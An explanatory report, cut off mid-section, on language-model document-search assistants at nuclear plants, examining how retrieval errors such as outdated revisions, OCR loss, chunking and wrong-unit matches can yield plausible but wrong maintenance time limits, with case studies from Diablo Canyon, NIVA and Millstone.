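# Language models that answer questions from nuclear plant records: safety and assurance, with a comparison to other critical infrastructure

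## What are these systems, and how could a wrong answer cause harm?

Nuclear power plants depend on written records such as operating limits, procedures, drawings, maintenance histories and reports of past faults. Some plants have begun to search these records with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Staff type a question in plain English, and the software returns a short answer, usually with links to the source documents. Plants use the software to save time. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* quotes an estimate from Pacific Gas and Electric that staff at its Diablo Canyon plant in California spend about 15,000 hours a year on such searches.

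These systems can affect safety even though they do not operate the reactor's controls, because staff use the records to decide what work to do, how to do it, and how long a piece of safety equipment may stay out of service.

### What a plant keeps on file

Between November 2013 and January 2014, a pump at Unit 3 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut tripped (shut itself down) three times because its turbine ran too fast. The cause was a wrong bearing in the linkage that moves the turbine's steam valve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent inspectors, and their report, *Millstone Power Station* (2014), refers to nearly every kind of record that a plant keeps.

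Mechanics had overhauled the valve in spring 2013 under a work order, the document that authorises and describes one job. The work order referred them to a maintenance procedure for the linkage, but the procedure had no step for tightening the nut that holds the bearing in place. The nut worked loose within three months, and the plant's owner, Dominion, revised the procedure. Dominion revised it again after staff found a drawing of the turbine's governor (its speed regulator) with information about excessive valve travel that the procedure lacked. The procedure went from revision 2-01 to 2-05 in little more than a year. Plants treat procedures and drawings as controlled documents, which means they track the current approved revision and only that revision is valid for work.

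Under Millstone's technical specifications, Dominion had 72 hours to fix the pump before it had to shut the reactor down. Technical specifications are the part of an operating licence that sets limits on plant conditions and on how long equipment may be out of service.

Faults go into the corrective action programme. The NRC's *Corrective Action Program* defines this as the system a utility uses to find and fix problems, which includes judging their safety significance, ranking them and tracking them until they are corrected. Each entry is a condition report. In December 2013 Millstone staff filed separate reports on the valve's jerky movement, rust-coloured residue on the linkage, and a part that dragged instead of rolling. Plants also share knowledge of faults, which is called operating experience. In 2010, for example, the NRC had circulated a notice about repeated failures of this type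 of pump.

Much of the rest sits in databases of work orders, spare parts and equipment. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian nuclear operator, took too long to find information that already existed. Vendor manuals were generic, database tables and fields had obscure names, and local procedures were scattered across documents of uneven quality.

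### Two routes to an answer

A large language model (LLM) is trained on a great deal of text and produces an answer one token (a word fragment) at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Training gives it general knowledge of how reactors work, but not the private maintenance history of a particular unit. Without that information, the model may still produce a fluent but invented answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

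Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) runs a search before the model answers. The term dates from 2020, according to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025). Beforehand, software splits the documents into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred tokens, and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts each question in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer from those chunks. In this basic form, the LLM plays no part in the retrieval, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) points out. If the search returns the wrong page, the model will base its answer on that page. More elaborate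 versions let the model call the search tools itself and try again.

Working systems add steps. The Ontario assistant first rewrites the question in the plant's vocabulary, expanding acronyms but leaving exact identifiers unchanged. It then searches by both meaning and exact wording, because a panel code or table name has little meaning for an embedding to capture. It ranks the results, drops the lowest-ranked chunks if the results don't all fit in the available space, and attaches links to the sources.

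Other questions can't be answered from a single page. Answering "How many times did our auxiliary feedwater pumps trip in the last five years?" requires counting records, so the software has to query a database rather than retrieve the ten most similar passages. The model can write the query in the database language SQL (natural language to SQL, or NL-to-SQL), or it can choose a prepared function and fill in parameters such as the system and the dates (function calling). The database returns what the query specifies, so a query with the wrong unit or date range returns a precise but wrong number.

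### The running example

One question will serve for both routes: "How long may Unit 2 operate with one auxiliary feedwater train out of service?"

In a pressurised-water reactor, water in the steam generators carries heat away from the reactor's coolant. Auxiliary feedwater keeps the steam generators supplied when the normal supply fails. According to Entergy's *Technical Specification Prohibited Condition Due to Turbine Driven Auxiliary Feedwater Pump Failure* (2013), the auxiliary system at Indian Point 3 in New York had two trains with electric pumps, each able to supply all the water required, and a third with a steam-driven pump of about twice that capacity. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all feedwater in June 1985. According to the NRC, both steam generators went dry and stopped working as a heat sink, and pressure in the reactor coolant rose until a relief valve opened.

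With three trains, a plant can afford to run for a while on two. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, a template numbered NUREG-1431 and last revised in 2021, sets out how long. These are its main limits for a plant with three trains at power:

| Equipment out of service | Time allowed before shutdown must begin |
|---|---|
| One of the two steam supplies to the turbine-driven pump | 7 days |
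| One train, for any other reason | 72 hours |
| One steam supply to the turbine-driven pump, and one motor-driven train | 24 or 48 hours, depending on the plant's design |
| Two trains, for other reasons | None |
| All three trains | Work to restore one train must start immediately; the requirement to shut down waits until one is back |

If the 72 hours run out, the operators have 6 hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, in which it no longer generates power, and typically 18 hours to reach a cooler state. The template also lets a plant with an approved programme use its current level of risk to calculate a different time limit.

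Unit 2 belongs to an imaginary two-unit Westinghouse plant with three trains per unit. Its licence copies the standard wording without the risk-based option. If a motor-driven pump is out of service and everything else is in order, the right answer is 72 hours. A real plant is bound only by its own licence, as stated in the template. The numbering can also differ. Millstone's 72-hour limit was in specification 3.7.1.2, but it is in 3.7.5 in the template.

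If a steam supply to the turbine-driven pump is also shut off, the limit falls to 24 or 48 hours. That row of the table is newer than the others. The NRC (2007) announced it as a change to the standard specifications, following a proposal from an industry group, the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF). The TSTF (2007) proposed 48 hours for plants whose remaining equipment could still deliver all the flow that the safety analysis requires after a feedwater or steam line break, and 24 hours for other plants. An assistant working from an earlier edition would not find this limit.

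### Faithful and still wrong

An answer is faithful if it states only what the retrieved material supports. It is correct if it is true and applies to the plant, unit and date in question. Suppose the search index for Unit 2 still holds a scanned page from an old operations handbook, which gives a limit of seven days for any single train, and a licence amendment has since shortened that limit. The assistant retrieves the page and answers "seven days", with a working link. The answer is faithful to the page but incorrect, because the limit that now applies is three days. It also looks plausible, because seven days is the current limit for a different fault.

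Mistakes of this sort also happen at real plants. Mercier and colleagues list stale procedures among the failures in their pilot, along with ambiguous terms and questions too vague to search on.

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer? (2026)* notes that an answer can also be correct while its citations fail to support it, for instance when the model answers from its training and attaches a loosely related page. In the research literature, "faithful" also has a second, stricter sense. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, reserve the word for citations to passages that the model used in producing the answer, and in their experiments up to 57 per cent of citations failed that test. A matching citation is therefore weak evidence of where an answer came from. For plant staff, the more pressing problem is that the cited page may not be the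 governing one.

### From the answer to the plant

A work planner at the invented plant wants to replace the bearings on one of Unit 2's motor-driven pumps, which will take four days including testing. The planner asks the assistant for the limit, gets "seven days", and schedules the job with three days to spare. The schedule goes into a work package, along with the work order, procedure steps, drawings, parts and tests that the mechanics will carry.

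The first barrier is document control. The handbook page is not a valid source for anything, and a planner who opens the current technical specifications before using the number will catch the error. A reviewer then checks the package, and would also catch the error by consulting the specifications independently. But the review adds no independent source if the reviewer only clicks the link in the package, which opens the same old page with the same number, or asks the same assistant, which will probably give the same answer.

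Paper-based checks can fail even when no software is involved. Dominion revised its assessment of whether the Millstone pump was fit for service five times in about three months. It later studied the pump's failures and found that one of those revisions involved approving an uncontrolled copy.

The next barrier is the control room, where licensed operators decide when a train counts as out of service and start the clock. At Indian Point 3, in March 2013, a crew began a full-flow test of the turbine-driven pump at about five in the morning. The pump delivered about 400 gallons a minute instead of the required minimum of 726, and at 6:17 the operators entered the 72-hour condition. A crew doing the same at Unit 2, using Unit 2's current specifications, would see at once that a four-day job does not fit within the limit. This is the strongest of the human barriers, because the operators have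 a duty to apply the limit and do not depend on the planner's file to know it.

If they notice late, with the pump already taken apart, the likely result is a rushed repair or an unplanned shutdown. Millstone came close to this in January 2014. Dominion had finished its repairs but could not complete the required tests before the 72 hours expired, so it asked the NRC for three more days and received two. Dominion found the wrong bearing only after the pump was back in service.

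If every check fails, Unit 2 runs for a fourth day with one train missing. That breaches its licence but harms nobody unless the normal feedwater and the remaining trains also fail during that time. Automatic protection would shut the reactor down and signal the pumps to start. The standard specifications require regular tests that each pump starts on a signal, but a dismantled pump cannot start. A plant built like Indian Point 3 would have less margin than the number of trains suggests, because its turbine-driven pump starts automatically but delivers water only after an operator acts. With one motor-driven pump out of service, only the other would supply water automatically.

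The Millstone case gives some idea of how large such a risk is. NRC analysts estimated that the unreliable pump had raised the frequency of core damage by several chances in a million per year, mostly through fires that would drive operators out of the control room and leave that one pump as the credited source of water. The NRC later confirmed the finding as "white", meaning low to moderate safety significance. The wrong bearing had been in place for almost nine months. A one-day overrun would add far less risk, so the larger worry is an undetected error that planners repeat on job after job.

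### Four uses, by consequence

How much a mistake matters depends on what staff use the software for.

| Use | Output in the example | What the user must do to catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a document | A link to Unit 2's auxiliary feedwater specification | Read the page, and notice if it belongs to another unit or an old revision |
| Summarising a document | Three sentences on the limits | Open the original, because a summary that omits an exception gives no sign of it |
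| Answering a question | "72 hours" | Decide to check a number that is ready to go into a schedule |
| Advising an action | "Start on Monday; the pump will be back in time" | Check the limit, and also the length of the job and the state of the other trains |

Operators and vendors mostly describe their products as belonging near the top of this table. Pacific Gas and Electric calls the tool at Diablo Canyon a "copilot" and says it is not a "decision-maker". An NRC spokesperson explained in Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?* that a US plant would need either NRC approval or a documented finding of minimal effect if advice reached safety-related equipment (the legal class relied on to prevent or limit an accident).

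In practice, the rows overlap. The Diablo Canyon software shows short summaries while staff search. The Markup acknowledges that these summaries could be wrong, though they would not change the documents themselves. That helps if people go on to read the documents, but a planner who wants one number and sees it in the summary has been given an answer, however the product is described.

### Wrong answers and missing ones

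Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, the company that makes the Diablo Canyon tool, argues that a failed search carries little risk because the worker can "just fall back" on the old way of searching. This holds when the worker knows the search has failed. If the assistant reports that it found no limit for Unit 2, it has abstained, and the planner will look it up. The risk arises when an answer leaves something out and the worker can't tell that it is missing.

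Suppose the planner also asks, "Has this pump failed before?", and the search misses an earlier trip because the condition report used another name for the pump. The reply is "No earlier failures found." The reviewer can check this only by searching again, because the reply contains no figure or citation. It may even be true of the records the software searched. Entergy's report on the Indian Point pump includes a similar search, done by people, who looked through three years of event reports for failures of the auxiliary feedwater system to meet its specification and found none. That result is useful because it states the period and the type of record searched, without which "none found" would tell the planner very little.

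Millstone shows the harm a missed record can do and the limits of better searching. Two of the three December condition reports, on the jerky valve and the rusty residue, predate the second trip, and all three predate the third. Someone who had read them together with the NRC's 2010 notice on repeated pump failures would have had reason to suspect the linkage. A good assistant might have put them on one screen, but it would have been showing them to people who had already discounted much of the evidence. Dominion's staff had written the reports and closed them without pursuing the cause, and when Dominion later considered the notice, it concluded that the events described there did not specifically apply.

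Mercier and colleagues designed their assistant to state its uncertainty when the evidence for an answer is weak. This protects a planner who asks for a limit and gets a poor match. It protects less well when the planner asks for a pump's history, because a list of two past failures, each correctly cited, looks complete even if the files record five.

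## Where are they in use, and what are they allowed to do?

Most operators of US nuclear plants took up some kind of AI tool in 2026, mainly for searching records and preparing paperwork. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which reported in October that the operators of nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered such tools during the year and that most had accepted. Acceptance does not show how heavily staff use the tools, since it could mean anything from a few trial accounts to daily searches by planners.

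Two of the best-known products come from Atomic Canyon, a company that started in 2023 in San Luis Obispo, near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Neutron Enterprise searches the records of a single plant. The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) runs on the same platform and searches documents that the whole industry shares.

### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had planned to close Diablo Canyon by 2025, but in September 2022 California extended its operation to 2030. The plant had by then lost staff because of the planned closure, according to Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026), and PG&E had to prepare a licence renewal application of about 3,000 pages. In November 2024 PG&E announced that it would install Neutron Enterprise, which PG&E and the software's developer called the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear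 plant. The companies did not disclose the price, according to Nellis's Reuters report *California's only nuclear plant to use AI*.

PG&E introduced the tool in stages after the processors arrived at the end of 2024. In April 2025 the first users could search only public regulatory documents, according to The Markup, so the tool could not yet return an outdated page from the plant's own files. PG&E began a wider release in July 2025, with training sessions, and by autumn all 1,300 workers at the site had access. The tool now connects to six record systems and retrieves operating and maintenance procedures (the plant has more than 9,000), past design changes and regulatory requirements.

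It is less clear how much time this saves. PG&E's estimate of 15,000 hours a year is for all searching at the plant before the tool arrived. That is less than twelve hours for each of 1,300 workers, or seven to eight full-time jobs in all. The company's main example of a saving is an investigation into a single valve. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* quotes a PG&E supervisor who said it took 181 working days. Maureen Zawalick, a senior vice president at PG&E, later told Business Insider that twelve people would typically have needed about 180 days to collect the documents for such a case, and that the same team could do it in 40 days with Neutron. The 40 days is a projection, since PG&E did not repeat the investigation. The example also fits poorly with the yearly estimate, because twelve people working full time for 180 days would log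 about 17,000 hours, more than PG&E's figure for the whole plant in a year. Either the team spent much of its time on other work or the yearly estimate is too low.

When PG&E announced the project, it told Utility Dive that it would not have hard data on savings until staff had used the tool for some time. It has since called the reduction in search time significant, without giving a number, but it dates that reduction to January 2025, months before the tool was due to search the plant's own records.

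PG&E's rule that the tool is a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker" determines who is responsible for a decision, but not whether a planner may copy a time limit from a summary without opening the specification.

The list of permitted uses may also grow. In 2024 Zawalick expected later uses in maintenance, operations, design and engineering. Jordan Tyman, who oversees the project at the plant, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the next step was to use the search tool to help develop procedures, training and assessments. Drafting procedures would change the risk considerably. Someone who reads a wrong summary can still check it against the controlled document. But if a wrong step gets into a draft procedure and the reviewers miss it, the error becomes part of the controlled document, and checking the current revision will seem to confirm it.

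Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society accepted that a narrow document search could be useful, but told The Markup that she did not trust PG&E to limit its use of generative AI to that. The state-appointed Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, which had learned of the deal from the press, sent a representative on two fact-finding visits in December 2024 and January 2025. It concluded that the use of AI was positive and raised no safety concerns for the time being. The tool did not yet cover internal documents when the visits took place, so the committee assessed a much more limited version than the one 1,300 people can now use.

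### An assistant for the whole industry

NIVA began as a joint project of three industry bodies. Its sponsor is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which US plants share operating experience and set standards for one another. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded by power companies, manages the project. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, contribute technical work. The three bodies chose Atomic Canyon as developer through a competitive solicitation that opened in 2025, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*.

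A committee oversees the work. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists its members as the three industry bodies and five operators: Constellation, PG&E, Southern, Ontario Power Generation and NextEra. These organisations know what plant staff need and would suffer from a bad product, but they are also the product's sponsors and customers, and PG&E already buys from the same developer. The committee includes no regulator or outside testing laboratory.

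Atomic Canyon delivered a first version of the portal in the third quarter of 2025. Plants then tried the assistants for six months. Constellation, which runs 21 reactors at 12 sites, was among the early users. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon and the industry bodies opened NIVA to all commercial nuclear plants that belong to those bodies.

NIVA launched with two assistants. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions from NRC guides and technical reports, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of past events by meaning as well as by keyword, and users can then ask follow-up questions about the results. Atomic Canyon says its Neutron product connects to a station's licensing basis, procedures and maintenance history, while NIVA works from the industry's collective knowledge (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant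 for US nuclear fleet*).

The distinction matters for the planner at Unit 2. If the planner asks how long the unit may run with one auxiliary feedwater train out of service, the Knowledge Assistant might well find the NRC's standard template and answer "72 hours". That is right for Unit 2 but would be wrong at a plant with a different limit, even though the citation would still lead to a genuine, current NRC document. The Operating Experience Assistant suits a different question, such as whether pumps of this type have tripped elsewhere.

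Robert Austin of EPRI presented NIVA at an NRC symposium in March 2026, about five months before the fleetwide opening. He warned on his title slide that all the screenshots showed "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". The screenshots therefore can't serve as evidence of accuracy, although the warning was a sensible precaution in front of a regulator and doesn't mean that the answers were wrong.

At the launch, the operator was more guarded than the vendor. Frank Sturniolo, a senior vice president at Constellation, said the company was "exploring" how AI tools could help its employees find and apply expertise. Trey Lauderdale of Atomic Canyon said NIVA's availability showed that AI in nuclear power was "real, operational, and ready to be deployed responsibly at a fleetwide scale".

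### From finding records to advising action

The third planned assistant, for troubleshooting, would go further. Austin describes its output as AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it will guide staff step by step through mechanical and system problems and suggest which parts may have failed, citing a source for each suggestion so that engineers can check it before touching the equipment.

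As of March, EPRI had scheduled this module for the second quarter of 2026. When NIVA opened in August, Atomic Canyon was still developing the module and planned a restricted pilot with utilities for later in the year. It is unclear whether that pilot has begun.

Citations give less protection when an assistant diagnoses a fault than when it searches documents. A planner can settle a question about a time limit by reading the right page. A diagnosis infers the state of one machine from several pages, and it can be wrong even if every page is accurate. Suppose an engineer at Millstone had asked why the pump's turbine kept running too fast, and the assistant had blamed the governor and cited an earlier event at another plant. The citation would show that a governor had once failed that way, but not that Millstone's valve linkage had the wrong bearing, which someone had to find by examining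 the parts.

EPRI has also built a troubleshooting chatbot called TroubleBot. An engineer describes the problem and can upload drawings, manufacturers' manuals and design documents (Czeszumska, 2026, *AI in Action*). TroubleBot combines these with EPRI reports and general information about plant design, and returns a table of evidence that supports or refutes possible explanations, with the document and page for each item. Evidence against an explanation is useful to an engineer who already favours one, though the table can include only what the search has found. TroubleBot was in beta testing and open to EPRI members in March 2026, so some plant engineers could already use it, whatever the state of the NIVA pilot.

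### Other plants and suppliers

Southern Nuclear, which runs Vogtle in Georgia and other plants, had its employees build assistants with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose product. Burkett (2025) reports in *AI at work* that the company's Fleet Operating Experience agent went into use in June 2025. Teams that respond to equipment problems use it to find earlier events inside the company, and it helps staff prepare work packages. The head of Vogtle's employee safety programme developed another agent, which retrieves safety procedures and federal workplace rules. The company counted more than 850 active Copilot users by December 2025, a figure that covers all use of Copilot, not only these agents.

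Southern's choice raises some doubt about the need for specialized nuclear models, which are Atomic Canyon's main selling point. Lauderdale told Utility Dive that the company's early attempts with general language models failed because the models handled nuclear vocabulary poorly. Atomic Canyon then trained its own search models, called FERMI, on 53 million pages of NRC documents. About a year later, Southern apparently found a general product good enough for daily work. General models had improved by then, and searching one company's event reports may be easier than searching the NRC's whole archive. Nobody has published a comparison of the two tools on the same questions.

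Nuclearn, another US start-up, reports more than 65 US partners, including many operating plants and NuScale, a developer of small reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NuScale wants tools grounded in its proprietary knowledge. Nuclearn's software finds how a plant solved an earlier problem and speeds up filings to the government. The company is also moving into licensing judgements. The programme for the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a September 2025 talk by Nuclearn's Brad Fox on how AI is changing "50.59 applicability". Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations sets out when a plant may change its design or procedures without asking the NRC first. A mistake in applying this rule could let a change go ahead without a legally required review.

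TerraPower, which is developing an advanced reactor, presented a document search bot at the NRC's March 2025 symposium. Its staff work mainly with design and licensing documents because the company doesn't have decades of maintenance records to search. Ontario Power Generation has piloted the assistant that Mercier and colleagues describe for its asset management records, and has also helped oversee NIVA.

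In Britain, safety case engineers at Sellafield, a site devoted largely to decommissioning and nuclear waste, use an assistant called DANI2 to find relevant good practice among thousands of documents. The consultancy PA Consulting built and deployed it in three months. Its guardrails make it decline questions outside its purpose, such as how to make a pizza. This keeps staff from using it as a general chatbot, but it doesn't help when an engineer asks a relevant question about a document that is missing from the index.

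### How close to operations?

IEEE Spectrum reported that NIVA and Nuclearn's models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". This is accurate if "operations" means the reactor's controls. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Spectrum article, gives Lauderdale's view that AI will not make operating decisions in the short or long term. He was less categorical in 2025, when he told The Markup that he did not want AI running his nuclear plant "right now".

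In maintenance, however, Southern's staff already use an assistant to prepare the packages that mechanics take to the equipment, and the troubleshooting tools are meant to influence which part an engineer inspects first. People make the final decision in each case, but the software helps determine what they know when they decide.

### Reported results

PG&E, Atomic Canyon and NIVA's sponsors have not published error rates for Neutron Enterprise or NIVA, or results from NIVA's six-month pilot. Most public claims about how well these and similar tools perform come from the companies that sell or use them.

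| Claim | Who makes it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Search results are 40% more accurate than those of existing products | Atomic Canyon, the vendor, in Utility Dive | The FERMI search models, which find passages but do not write the answers |
| Diablo Canyon proved that the AI handles nuclear jargon without dangerous errors | Nuclear Engineering International, in its report of the NIVA launch | No data |
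| Searches that could take up to a year now take minutes | PA Consulting, the supplier, about Sellafield | The supplier's own client story |
| Staff get past operating experience within minutes | Southern Nuclear, the operator, in Burkett | The company's own account, with no accuracy figures |
| 80% of test questions answered correctly or partly correctly | EPRI, in Czeszumska | Early tests of an experimental tool for decommissioning records, on questions that experts selected |

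Only EPRI's figure counts correct answers, and it is for a different system from NIVA. It also combines correct and partly correct answers, which a plant would want reported separately. For example, an answer of "72 hours" is partly correct if it omits the shorter limit that applies when a steam supply is also shut off, but a planner who followed it could breach the licence.

Even a sponsored article, *AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026), describes nuclear utilities' results from AI so far as mixed. In September 2025, the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* noted that the industry had no standard way to compare the quality and reliability of such products. Atomic Canyon, a vendor, and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, agreed to develop and release benchmarks for retrieval systems and language models in nuclear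 work. The laboratory's involvement should make the benchmarks more credible, but Atomic Canyon will be helping to write the test for its own products.

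## Why does document search with a language model return wrong answers?

Document search is a chain of steps, from extracting the text on a page to attaching citations to the answer. Each step works only with what the previous one passed on, so later steps cannot recover a footnote lost during text extraction, and nothing in the answer will show that it is missing.

The planner's question about Unit 2's auxiliary feedwater can go wrong at every step, even if nobody has tampered with the files.

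### From page to text

Many older records exist only as scans, so software has to convert them to text using optical character recognition (OCR). *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) found errors even on clean pages, including a pressure value that was wrong by six orders of magnitude. An engineer would probably notice that error, but a time limit with one wrong digit is harder to spot. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark that grades extraction errors by severity, puts wrong digits and a dropped "not" in its most serious class.

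OCR can also read every character correctly but lose formatting that changes the meaning. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) tested ten OCR tools on 570 difficult documents from industry. In one example, a contract had a 90-day deadline and a $5,000 penalty struck out and replaced with 60 days and $2,000. The OCR kept all the words but lost the strikethrough, which left a clause with two deadlines and two penalties. The language model's output attributed the contradiction to bad drafting. On documents whose formatting carries meaning, the tools scored 82.9% for accuracy, but only about 53% of the answers based on their output were right. A marked-up page from a licence amendment is vulnerable to the same error. If "7 days" is struck out and replaced with "72 hours", OCR that loses the strikethrough will extract both.

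Models do better on watermarked pages, where Sun and colleagues measured 80.5% for the text and 90.2% for the answers. A model can usually infer a garbled word from the words around it, but it can rarely infer a missing strikethrough that way.

Tables are among the hardest elements to extract, according to the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026). *AgenticOCR* (2026) reports that its own model often extracted a single row or cell without the headers or surrounding text. Suppose a handbook lists the plant's limits in a table with one column per unit, and a footnote gives the shorter limit that applies when a steam supply is also shut off. An assistant that extracted only the cell could retrieve "72 hours" without the heading that identifies the unit or the footnote that shortens the limit.

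Sun and colleagues tried giving the model images of the retrieved pages, but accuracy fell from about 74% to 53%. A plant can still show the page image next to the answer, so that the planner has a chance to see the footnote.

### Cutting the text into chunks

Ontario Power Generation has redesigned its document search twice, as de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*. Some of them also worked on the company's asset management assistant. The documents were rate-case filings, which the company submits to the Ontario Energy Board when it seeks approval for its prices, rather than plant procedures. The difference matters because an old filing is still a valid record of its year, while an old procedure is not valid for work.

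The first design cut documents into chunks of 500 to 800 tokens, or very roughly 400 to 600 words, which can separate a rule from its exception. In the NRC's template, the 72-hour limit for a single train comes just before a shorter limit for a motor-driven train and a steam supply together. If a chunk ends between them, a search for "one train out of service" finds the 72-hour limit in a chunk that doesn't mention the shorter one.

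Splitting a document along its own divisions helps, because Unit 2's specification for auxiliary feedwater, for example, could then stay in one piece with all its conditions. But better splitting doesn't correct errors in the extracted text. When Sun and colleagues had a language model split documents by meaning, the accuracy lost to OCR errors hardly changed (16.2 points against 16.7).

### Searching by word and by meaning

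Keyword search commonly uses the BM25 formula. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) explains that BM25 gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and the formula lowers the scores of long passages. Embedding search instead represents the question and the passage as lists of numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry, and adds up the products, with a higher total indicating a closer meaning.

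Keyword search can miss a passage that calls the system "emergency feedwater". Embedding search will probably find it, but may barely distinguish Unit 1's specification from Unit 2's, because the two texts differ by little more than a digit. Ontario Power Generation combined the two scores:

S = αS_semantic + (1 − α)S_keyword

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The formula comes with an admissibility filter, which admits only chunks from the right exhibit and rate-case year, however well others score. A plant would filter by unit and revision instead. With invented scores and α set at 0.6, the planner's question might produce this:

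| Chunk | Semantic score | Keyword score | S | Passes the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old handbook page, Unit 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | No, out of date |
| Current specification, Unit 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Current specification, Unit 1 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.75 | No, wrong unit |

The old page has the highest score on both measures, so it ranks first for any α. Hybrid search helps with synonyms and equipment codes, but neither of its scores depends on whether a document is in force, so only the filter removes the old page.

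### Old revisions and the wrong unit

A document that overrides another often uses different words. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a software flaw is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question closely, but the release note announcing the fix ranked 420th among 2,300 documents because it describes a new version, not a vulnerability. A licence amendment that only lists replacement pages would be just as hard to find from the planner's question.

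Bacellar measured how often the top five search results included the controlling document and so allowed a correct answer. With embedding search, they included it for 27% of software flaws, 17% of overruled US Supreme Court decisions and 6% of drug records. A two-stage search, which finds a relevant document and then looks for later ones about the same item, raised these figures to 98%, 93% and 77%.

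If search returns both the old and the new text, the model still has to choose which one applies. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a construction tender in which a 2024 addendum cancels a 2022 change to the required grade of concrete. Ordinary search returns the original and both amendments without indicating which one binds the builder.

Filtering by revision and unit deals with this, provided the software applies the filters before it ranks anything. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested such a filter on software manuals. On 20 questions that named a version, accuracy rose from 55% to 100%. On ten questions about changes that no change log mentioned, the system got only six right, although ordinary retrieval did far worse. Plant staff could have the same difficulty if they asked when a step was removed from a procedure whose revision notes never mentioned the removal.

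In *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a larger test of a system they sell. The system searches about 73,000 Chinese government documents, many of them near-duplicates from different cities or years, and filters them by date, region and type of applicant. On 200 questions it scored 97.7 out of 100, against 88.1 for a general search service from Google. Seven of the Google service's answers were wrong despite citing 13 documents on average. One gave an allowance as 80,000 yuan when the rule sets it at 200,000. The two systems also used different models and indexes, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the filters.

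A filter can remove the right document if its label is wrong. If someone has filed Unit 2's current specification under Unit 1, a strict filter for Unit 2 will remove it, though an unfiltered search might still find it. Wang and colleagues therefore let a label exclude a document only when the software's confidence in the label is high, and relax the filters one at a time if too little evidence remains. At a plant, relaxing the unit filter would let Unit 1's limits back in, so the answer would have to include a warning to the planner that the filter had been relaxed.

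Plants also have to update the index whenever a document is revised, and the usual tests do not cover this. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that the common benchmarks for search agents use fixed collections of documents.

### Ranking, and what fits in the input

After the search, a second model re-ranks the results by processing the question together with each passage, which is slower than comparing embeddings but usually more accurate. It can still rank the wrong text too high. A handbook sentence such as "any one train may be out of service for seven days" answers the planner's question more directly than a formal table does, and the exception about steam supplies may rank too low to be included.

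Ontario Power Generation's first design sent the model the top search results, typically 15,000 to 25,000 tokens. Sending more text does not reliably help, because the model then has more trouble picking out the relevant facts. De Costa and colleagues call this "context rot" and define context efficiency as η = R/B, where R is the number of relevant tokens and B is the total number in the input.

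Suppose the 72-hour rule takes up 300 tokens of a 20,000-token input, and the exception, another 200 tokens, is missing. Then η is 300/20,000, or 1.5%. Doubling the input might bring in the exception, but η would fall to 500/40,000, or 1.25%. A better search that returned only five 650-token chunks, including both passages, would raise η to 500/3,250, or about 15%. But an input containing only the 72-hour rule would score 100% and still omit the exception, so high efficiency doesn't guarantee a complete answer.

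The first design searched only once per question, and the model could not retrieve more chunks if the right one was missing. The engineers could only raise the number of chunks retrieved for every question, without being sure that this would include it. Errors were easier to trace, however, because the same question always retrieved the same chunks and anyone could repeat the search.

### Letting the model search again

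In the second design, the model calls the search tool itself. Each search returns about five chunks, and the model can then rephrase the query, narrow it to one exhibit or year, or search elsewhere. At Unit 2, the model could find the 72-hour rule and then search for exceptions to it.

It can also have a smaller model read a whole document and report back. The rule for doing so is:

Read the whole document if ΔU > λ_TΔT + λ_CΔC

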